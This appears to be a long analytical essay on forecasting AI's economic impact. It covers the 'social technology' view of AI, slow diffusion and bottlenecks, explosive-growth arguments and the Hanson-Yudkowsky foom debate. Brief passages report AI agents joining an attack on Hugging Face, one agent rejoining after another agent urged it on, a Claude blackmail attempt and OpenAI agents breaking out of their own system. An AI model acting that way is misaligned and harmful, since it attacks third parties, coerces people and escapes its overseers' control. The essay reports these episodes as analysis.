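The simplest complaint is that Shalizi has only renamed the Industrial Revolution. Calling it a singularity doesn't identify a cause, and neither does calling AI a social technology, if the term is broad enough. The writer William Cullerne Bown objected that language models are unlike markets, which produce a single number, and elections, which pick a winner. Farrell replied that bureaucracies produce systems of categories, which people can use for many purposes, much as they use language models. His answer is fair for bureaucracies, but he also mentions spreadsheets. Spreadsheets, democracy and ChatGPT have so little in common that calling something a social technology predicts almost nothing about it.

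The model explains more when it specifies a mechanism. In the Chicago case, the grades ignored differences in quality within each grade, which elevator companies could exploit and farmers could not. Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted who would lose. An analyst could do the same for an AI system that screens job applicants by finding out which differences it ignores and who can take advantage of them. This kind of explanation works for one system at a time. It doesn't predict how capable AI will become or how quickly.

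It also leaves the start of the Industrial Revolution unexplained. China under the Song dynasty had large markets and a professional civil service, but no industrial revolution followed. Britain wasn't much of a democracy when growth began to speed up, since only a small minority of men could vote before 1832. Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because wages were high and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Markets and bureaucracies helped industry spread once it existed, but they don't explain why growth sped up when and where it did. Forecasters need that explanation to judge whether AI will speed up growth again.

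The model's biggest problem is its central example, because anyone who had forecast the nineteenth century from earlier growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Farrell and Shalizi accept that a rupture happened and that people living before it could not foresee what followed, so they can no longer argue that huge changes don't happen. They can claim only that the last rupture took a long time and happened through institutions. That is useful evidence, but it comes from one case, or two if the move to farming counts.

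Shalizi makes a separate argument against a future singularity in a footnote to *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), where he mocks people who see a rising curve and conclude that it will go to infinity. This is a good reply to some extrapolations, but not to Ord or Davidson, who don't expect growth to become infinite and base their scenarios on a feedback loop.

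Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a friendly review of the May 2026 essay, finds a different gap. Farrell and Shalizi call the singularity a myth but barely explain why people believe it. The review's Marxist answer is that capitalism makes the products of human labour look like independent powers. Its evidence is that Vinge described four routes to a singularity, three of which kept people involved, but only the route through superhuman machines is still famous. A simpler explanation is that engineers have made more spectacular progress in machine intelligence than in the other three.

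### When a library starts to act

All the comparisons with markets and libraries assumed that AI would remain something people use. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial agent was possible in principle, but thought that such systems were still very far from human abilities. They also thought that making language models bigger would not turn them into agents. A month later, Shalizi more bluntly compared worrying that language models would become uncontrollable to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. He argued that a language model estimates which text is likely to follow other text, and that a prompt telling it to be an agent only makes it produce text that fits that description. He wrote that such models do not reason or plan, and do not have goals even in the way a thermostat does.

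Events soon tested this. In August 2025, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell observed that even Sam Altman was still playing down human-level AI. Six months later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since (republished by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). In another post, Willison (2026) recorded the computer scientist Donald Knuth's announcement that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. In a later post, Willison (2026) reported that by August an OpenAI model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had made significant progress for at least a decade. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful'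 AI*, Salvaggio (2026) warned that the move to agents had made AI critics' job harder.

Farrell and Shalizi responded in October. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) explains that an agent combines a language model with a harness, an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions and reports the results. To prove a theorem, the model writes a possible proof and the harness passes it to Lean, a proof-checking language, which accepts it or returns an error. The model reads any error and tries again. Hacking agents work the same way, except that the feedback comes from the computer under attack.

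Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, compare language models to the oral poets of 1930s Yugoslavia. These singers learned stock characters, phrases and scenes, and built a new version of an epic at each performance instead of memorising thousands of lines. A language model has learned the equivalent for mathematics, programming and nearly everything else people have written down. It can therefore combine ideas from distant fields, and a harness lets it act on them. Shalizi and Farrell reject both the view that AI merely parrots its sources and the view that it is a coming god. They criticise the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who likened the agents that attacked Hugging Face to Alexander the Great, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks people should accept what is coming before the proof is overwhelming.

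This account explains some strange behaviour well. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent seemed to realise what it was involved in and stopped. It rejoined after another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If a model acts by continuing a story, a dramatic message can move it into a different story. Anthropic likewise traced Claude's attempt at blackmail in one incident to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive.

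But accepting the account also means giving up much of what Shalizi claimed in 2025. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it keeps acting until the room reaches a set temperature, and an agent that revises a proof until Lean accepts it has a goal in the same sense. The model without a harness may still have no goals, but the systems that companies deploy include the harness. The comparison to a card catalogue also doesn't fit OpenAI's agents, which more or less broke out of their own computer system and into someone else's.

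Shalizi and Farrell may well be right that AI's abilities come from compressed human culture, but human mathematicians also learn from libraries. The source of an ability does not limit it, and Good's loop requires only that AI can design better AI, whether or not it has a mind. Their account would bear more on whether this loop can happen if it implied that AI must slow down once it has combined most of what people have already written. Ten solved problems do not settle whether AI must slow down, since the solutions might have combined existing ideas in new ways, but they do show that combining existing ideas can achieve much more than the word "catalogue" suggests.

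Shalizi's own checklist is another reason not to be reassured by the denial of agency. In 2010 he wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand and treat people as disposable, although they have neither intelligence nor purposes. If so, a system can get out of control without beliefs or desires. On this point, the 2010 post is a better guide to AI agents than the 2025 one.

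One co-author of the 2025 paper now combines the social view with agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it is godlike. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy that his records made possible. They find something similar inside today's AI. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its reasoning increasingly becomes a debate between several points of view, and strengthening that debate improves its accuracy.

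They conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but this is not the explosion Good described, because their account does not require AI to design better AI. Their paper is more useful as evidence that the historical model does not need its weakest assumption. Institutions shape what people do even though people are agents, so they could also shape what AI agents do.

Evans and colleagues want governments to run AI systems that check other AI systems. A labour department's AI, for example, could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. A government could copy such auditors quickly and so expand its inspectorate much faster than Victorian Britain could. But many mill owners did not want to be inspected, and a shortage of inspectors was not the reason Parliament left the mills without paid ones until 1833.

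## Why powerful technologies change economies slowly

American factories took about forty years to gain much from the electric motor, even though it promised their owners higher profits. Economists explain such delays mainly in two ways. One is slow diffusion, since a new tool does little until people reorganise their work around it. The other is bottlenecks, since a tool that greatly speeds up some tasks leaves the others as slow as before. If slow diffusion is the problem with AI, anything that helps firms reorganise will speed up growth, whereas a bottleneck would hold growth back even if every firm used AI perfectly.

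### The electric motor

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machines, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both figures come from the economist Paul David's 1990 article on the delay, which *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) applies to AI.

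In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

The first electric factories kept this system. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the shafts that the old water and steam plant had turned, and little else in the mill had changed.

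Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally they put a separate motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. They could build single-storey factories with lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support the shafts. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

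The big gains came only with these new layouts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The table shows the spread of electric motors alongside productivity figures from Devine, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

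| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | about 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied half of all factory power, yet output per hour had risen by only 28 percent in twenty years. It rose by 72 percent over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because many owners bought motors and kept the old shafts as well. The number of motors in use would therefore have been a poor measure of electricity's effect on the economy.

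David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $10 per unit to run. A new electric factory would cost $11 per unit, $7 to run and $4 to pay for the building and machines, so the owner keeps the old one. Once it wears out, the owner must choose between a new steam factory at $14 per unit and an electric one at $11, and builds the electric one. Under these conditions, the better technology spreads only as fast as the old factories wear out.

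Other causes helped to produce the surge of the 1920s. Electricity became much cheaper from about the middle of the First World War. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. David and Wright give this change in the labour market as much weight as the motors. The forty years after Edison's first power stations therefore do not measure how long people need to learn a new technology. If power had become cheap and labour expensive in 1900, the surge might have come much sooner.

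### Steam and computers

Steam took longer still, partly because early engines were poorly suited to most jobs. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It burned so much coal that it paid mainly where coal was very cheap. It also moved up and down instead of round, so some early factories used steam only to pump water uphill, so that it could turn a water wheel on the way down. Locomotives needed smaller, high-pressure engines, which came about a century later. Even then, railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations.

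Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. Kishtainy explains that this was because the industries that used steam early on were a small fraction of the British economy, so even a large improvement in them hardly affected the total.

Better technology would have shortened some of these delays much more than others. Faster progress in engineering would have brought steam to the railways sooner. But electric motors were already good in 1900, and better ones would not have provided new factory buildings or people who knew how to lay them out.

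Computers followed a similar course, though more quickly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, as firms learned to use computers and new inventions such as the web made them more useful. Kishtainy suggests that AI's effects may arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, though not necessarily on the scale optimists expect.

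### Four stages, each with its own limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same general course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that its transformative effects will take decades. They use "normal" to describe even major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one when discussing AI progress. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

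| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Language models | Computing costs, and researchers who crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation, meaning new products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption by individuals and firms | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
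| Diffusion through society | Software tailored to each user | Changes to firms, social norms and laws |

The evidence for slow progress is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that somebody already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

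Learning from experience is slow for a similar reason. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours, by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but that process took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of cars on the road while they still drove badly.

Adoption figures can overstate how much a technology is used. In August 2024, a survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, AI would have to spread to another 4 percent of all working hours every year to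 add one percentage point to annual productivity growth.

*Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress comes from going back and forth between research and real use. Their account fits driving and medicine well, because developers learn from real roads and patients. It is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. AI research falls in between, because research directions take longer to test than code.

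Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time. That makes it hard to refute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that their worldview may sound "almost tautological", and they find it strange that interest in it surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. One model's performance, good or bad, is little evidence of how fast hospitals reorganise, so the view needs clearer tests. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports one from Narayanan, who would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

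### How one slow task limits the whole economy

Suppose diffusion were instant and every firm could use AI perfectly from tomorrow. Bottlenecks could still keep growth low. Imagine an economy that needs equal amounts of office work and physical work, and let a and b be the productivity of each. If neither can stand in for the other, total output is their harmonic mean, a type of average that the lower number dominates:

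output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

At first a, b and output are all 1. If AI makes office work twice as productive, output rises to 1.33. If it makes office work ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. Even infinitely productive office work raises output only to 2, because half the workforce starts in each kind of work. If a machine did all the office work, the office workers could move to physical work, which would double the number of people doing it.

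If a share s of all work, measured by its cost, becomes free, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. For example, if an economy spends 2 percent of its resources on writing software, making that work free would raise output by at most about 2 percent.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a productivity surge in one part of the economy looks much smaller in the total. American productivity rose during the 1920s by 76 percent in manufacturing, 14 percent on farms and 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, according to the estimates David and Wright use.

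Economists can test whether bottlenecks limit the gains from computing. In the example, office work's share of resources falls from 50 percent to 9 percent as it becomes ten times as productive. If AI could easily replace physical work too, firms would shift towards the cheaper input and its share would rise. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus used this idea to look for signs of runaway growth in American data. His tests included whether capital's share of income was rising and whether productivity growth was accelerating.

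Most of his tests gave evidence against a singularity. A few indicators were moving towards the threshold, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach it. In December 2025, Kishtainy reported that most of the conditions were still far from being met. He added that much of the economy is physical, so a machine that took over everything would also have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers.

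Nordhaus's results are good evidence about the computers of the past half century but weaker evidence about AI, because his data came from a period in which computers could store data and calculate but could not do most office jobs. Computers may be easier to substitute for people now than they were in 2010. Rerunning his tests every year would be worthwhile, since they could show a change before growth became dramatic.

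Charles Jones, whose equation Ord used to model self-improvement, calls such bottlenecks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a model with weak links to the history of American automation and extend it into the future. In their projection, machines take over more and more tasks, both in making goods and in finding new ideas, and growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but very gradually. By 2040, output is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19 percent higher.

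The Anthropic projection that Clark cited is far higher. If the American economy grew by 2 percent a year from about $30 trillion today, it would reach about $33 trillion in 2030. Clark's figure of $44 trillion is a third higher, ten years before Jones and Tonetti expect a gain of 4 percent. Their forecast depends heavily on the assumption that tasks will be automated at roughly the historical pace, which people who expect rapid change dispute.

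### AI in the economy of 2026

AI has gained users extraordinarily fast. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. That is a remarkable amount for such young companies, but it would have equalled only about a third of 1 percent of American output even if all of it had come from American customers.

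So far, the clearest effect of AI on output comes from building it rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data centre construction has raised American output by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money buys imports. Statisticians count a Taiwanese chip as American investment, then subtract it as an import because it was made abroad. The stock market boom that accompanied the construction brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

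Users often report large gains, and both findings could be right. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a 2026 study by Codreanu and colleagues, 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 percent said it had shrunk. When scientists can think of ideas faster but can't test them faster, much of the time they save goes into producing ideas that wait to be tested. These figures are self-reported, but the scientists had no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog.

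Output statistics also miss some benefits. Someone who gets good free advice from AI about a rash is better off, but national output does not rise, and may fall slightly if the advice replaces a paid appointment. The statistics missed similar benefits from computers, such as booking a flight in the middle of the night. These omissions are a reason to think AI has already helped people more than the figures show, but they give little support to forecasts of rapid growth in measured output, such as Clark's.

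The 2026 figures fit the pattern of electricity before 1919, with wide use but small gains. They would also fit a technology that will never have large effects, or one whose effects are about to arrive all at once. Very few of the rival forecasts imply that productivity should already have risen sharply.

### Why AI might spread faster

Several critics think that comparing AI to the electric motor makes people underestimate how quickly AI will spread. One reason is that AI needs no new wiring, since people already own the phones and laptops on which they use it, and a company can send a better model to everyone overnight. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, and all of them became widely used within years.

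The numbers of users support this argument about access. Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied that a product can be available to everybody long before people change how they work. Twice as large a share of adults had taken up generative AI as had taken up the personal computer, and in less time. But they doubted that it was really spreading faster, because a person who bought a computer in 1984 had spent a lot of money and probably meant to use it, whereas trying a chatbot costs nothing. This doubt was reasonable in early 2025 but is harder to maintain now that customers are paying for AI at a rate of $100 billion a year. Still, the electrical table shows that even heavy use can come well before the gains.

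A more important difference is that AI may itself be able to do the work of adoption. Electrification had to wait until enough architects and engineers had learned, in one plant after another, how to design a factory around unit drive. But if an AI agent learns how to move an insurance company's records into a new system, its developer can run thousands of copies, and each can start on a different company the same day.

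If AI becomes capable enough, it should be compared with a new employee rather than with a technology like electricity. An economy needs decades to absorb electricity, but a firm can absorb a capable new employee in weeks, because the employee asks questions, learns how the office works and looks for ways to be useful. An AI that could do the same would not require the firm to redesign itself first. If existing firms were too slow, somebody could start a new one that used AI for everything from the beginning, without having to wait for old equipment to wear out.

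This argument is strong wherever the delay comes from a shortage of skilled labour. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that building products still required people to write a lot of ordinary code by hand, sometimes about a million lines, but that limit has mostly gone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90 percent of its own code.

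The other limits are more about permission and trust. An agent can write a hospital's new software in a day, but it can't make doctors rely on that software, settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Employees also know things about their firm that nobody has written down, and they may not want to teach their replacements. Agents are therefore likely to shorten the delay much more in some fields than in others, and most in software, where they are already good and few rules restrict them.

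### AI that replaces workers

The bottleneck argument assumes that some tasks stay slow. Steam engines and computers left many tasks to people, so labour remained the scarce input. AI that could do everything a worker does would leave none, and the limit of 1/(1 − s) would grow without bound as s approached 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the set of valuable tasks keeps changing. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do, including work that doesn't exist today. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it. They also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them.

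*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies with the history of chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one machine. In 2017 he was still arguing that such teams could beat the best machine alone, although the human partner had become useless by about 2013. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor win their argument by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team. That criticism is fair, since a person who only approves the machine's moves is still part of a team, but their work has little economic value.

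Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess result and attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other jobs. Their critic offers the prediction of protein shapes as a counterexample. Human researchers had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy, and working faster would not have got them to the roughly 90 percent that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached. Still, neither chess nor protein folding shows what would happen to a nurse or a judge, whose work involves being responsible to other people. Customers may also prefer a human for some services, though the critic doubts that this preference will last long.

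The weak-link arithmetic has a consequence that both sides could use. Suppose that AI makes another tenth of all tasks free every ten years, and everyone whose task it takes moves to the tasks that remain:

| Share of tasks automated | Output compared with no automation | Average growth over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.3% a year |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 2.9% a year |
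| 80% | 5 times | 4.1% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 7.2% a year |

Automation proceeds at the same pace throughout, yet growth speeds up. Over the next nine years, as the share rises from 90 to 99 percent, output would grow tenfold, or about 29 percent a year. Bottlenecks therefore imply that growth will be slow for a long time, but it may not stay slow. Someone who saw only the first two decades would have little reason to expect the growth in the last one. The table overstates AI's effect because it assumes that automated tasks cost nothing and ignores shortages of land, energy and materials. Still, it suggests that modest growth in 2026 is weak evidence against an explosion later.

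### The case for explosive growth

Economists and AI forecasters had worked out the main arguments for such an explosion before most people had used a chatbot. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles every 2.6 years. He built on Roodman's work and argued that AI workers could restore the link between output and labour that falling birth rates had broken. He concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible by 2100.

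Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Their case for explosive growth does not require AI to discover anything. Suppose a machine costs $30,000 and earns $30,000 a year, after its running costs, by doing a person's job. An owner who reinvests the money can double the number of machines every year, whereas a human workforce takes decades to double. As the machines multiply, each new one earns less unless factories, power stations and technology grow along with them, but machines can build those too.

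They then went through nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought that most were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be very confident of explosive growth. Regulation was one of their main doubts, because governments have sometimes held back a valuable technology for decades. They were also unsure how quickly AI could take over the remaining tasks after the easy ones.

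The debate has since shifted from scientific discovery to ordinary work. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating jobs across the economy, because research and development accounts for a small part of growth. If they are right, an explosion in AI research would not be enough to make economic output explode, and forecasters should pay more attention to warehouses and accounts departments than to laboratories. Jones and Tonetti offer the most direct reply to the case for explosive growth. They accept that automation speeds up growth, but find that the weak links make the process take generations.

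The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Past automation supports Jones and Tonetti, since some tasks have always been much harder to mechanise than others. The best reason to doubt the pace they predict is that earlier machines each did one kind of work, while a single AI model can already draft contracts, write software and prove theorems. Robots are still much less capable, so progress seems most likely to stall in physical work.

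### From explaining bottlenecks to removing them

*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, and that a change could take fifty years and still be unlike anything before it. This is correct, but it barely affects the economic forecast. Much of the disagreement seems to have been caused by the word "normal".

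Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do not use the word in the main theses of *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. But they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. Their emphasis on taking action is newer.

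Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many heads of AI companies, expects superintelligence to remove bottlenecks. The other treats present institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but they ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by replacing parts of it with computer simulation. If such reforms succeeded, diffusion would speed up, and past delays would be a worse guide to the future. A forecast based on bottlenecks therefore has to include a guess about how hard people will try to remove them.

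Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals, who can use AI without redesigning a factory or persuading a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not safety. Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing certain models. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that an attack does less harm whichever model the attacker used.

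Their argument rests on comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. A ban at a single point therefore fails completely once somebody gets round it, whereas defences spread across hospitals, banks and software firms do not all fail together. Such a ban also restricts companies and ordinary users who have done nothing wrong.

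But resilience has to diffuse too. A hospital that wants to protect itself must find money, replace old software and train its staff, which are the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it appears. If institutions need decades to adapt, attackers will have the advantage for much of that time, and delaying the release of a dangerous model by even a few months could be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they admit that the US government has been bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. If it does not improve, they expect it to eventually take the extraordinary measures they oppose.

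## Choosing which past to compare with

American factories took forty years to gain much from the electric motor, but that delay is a guide to AI only if its causes also apply to AI. Writers have also compared AI to nuclear weapons, the origin of farming and the evolution of humans, and each comparison leads to a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and outcomes differ from class to class. An insurer estimating the lifespan of a smoker who runs marathons gets one answer from the records of smokers and another from those of marathon runners.

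The table shows what had changed ten years and about fifty years after four new things appeared. The first two rows use the doubling times that Robin Hanson estimated for his growth modes.

| New thing | Ten years later | About fifty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, 2 million years ago | Population up 0.003% | Population up 0.015% |
| Farming, about 4700 BC | Population up 0.8% | Population up 4% |
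| Electric power, 1882 | Motors drive very little factory machinery | Motors supply 78% of factory power |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Three countries have them, and the largest is 1,000 times as powerful as the first | Nobody has used one in war again, and most countries have promised not to build any |

Humans and farming would look like the least important of the four if judged by their first fifty years. Hanson drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same history because he projected how much growth sped up from one mode to the next, rather than the speed of growth itself. In 2008 he expected the economy to double every week to month in the next mode. Even at one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. So a forecaster who chooses farming as the right comparison still has to decide which feature of it to project.

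### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed mainly about the likelihood of "foom", in which a single AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

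Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse its audience had seen. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a few people with the right big idea do not get far ahead.

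Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the right method depended on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand every part. The record of past cases predicts better than any detailed plan when a new case resembles many earlier ones and has the same causes. But when new causes are at work, he argued, both methods fail, and the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and accept loose conclusions. Human engineers produced Moore's law while thinking at human speed. Yudkowsky was confident that progress would speed up if minds a million times as fast replaced them, but he would not say by how much.

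Hanson replied that every forecast ignores some details, and the skill is in choosing which ones to ignore. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour matters for displaying it on a wall. Hanson took his concepts from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases, but Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others had tested. Yudkowsky answered that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI under the word "singularity" nearly assumed the conclusion.

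Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, examined the evidence for relying on past cases. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline too. Their record was a much better guide than their plans, but essays are much alike, and nobody has a comparable record for self-improving AI. People choose whichever class of past cases suits them, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". One forum user had compared the singularity to beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky would have compared it to the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never treated one projection as settling the argument, and asked how well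 concepts such as "intelligence" had worked for others who used them.

Yudkowsky was right that experiments on homework cannot show how to forecast something new, but his method supports less than he wanted it to. He allowed himself loose conclusions, and "progress should speed up" is one of them. The claim that one project would overtake the whole world before anyone else could copy it is much more specific, and it needs evidence about how quickly ideas leak and how much a lead helps.

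Reasoning from history does not always lead to modest forecasts. Hanson thought inventions would accumulate gradually, but he also forecast an economy that doubles every month. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling of the debate, describes him as expecting gradual change, which is true of the inventions but not of the economic growth. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern would not continue.

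### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts tried to replace such arguments with a count of sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) expressed the size of each jump as years of progress at the old rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, which counted as a jump of 95 years.

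The researchers collected data on 38 trends, from ship size to chess ratings. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of these came from patchy data, so the team also judged whether each jump was clearly outside the earlier trend. Fourteen of the hundred-year jumps were, and these came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends.

The team had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so 12 in 38 is an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had a clear hundred-year jump about once every thousand years, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years. These figures support Hanson's view, but jumps are not negligible, since the clear hundred-year ones accounted for about 14 percent of all progress.

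Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships on that route. Once one could, it crossed about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. AI could produce a similar surprise if its reliability improved smoothly until companies could trust it to do a whole job alone.

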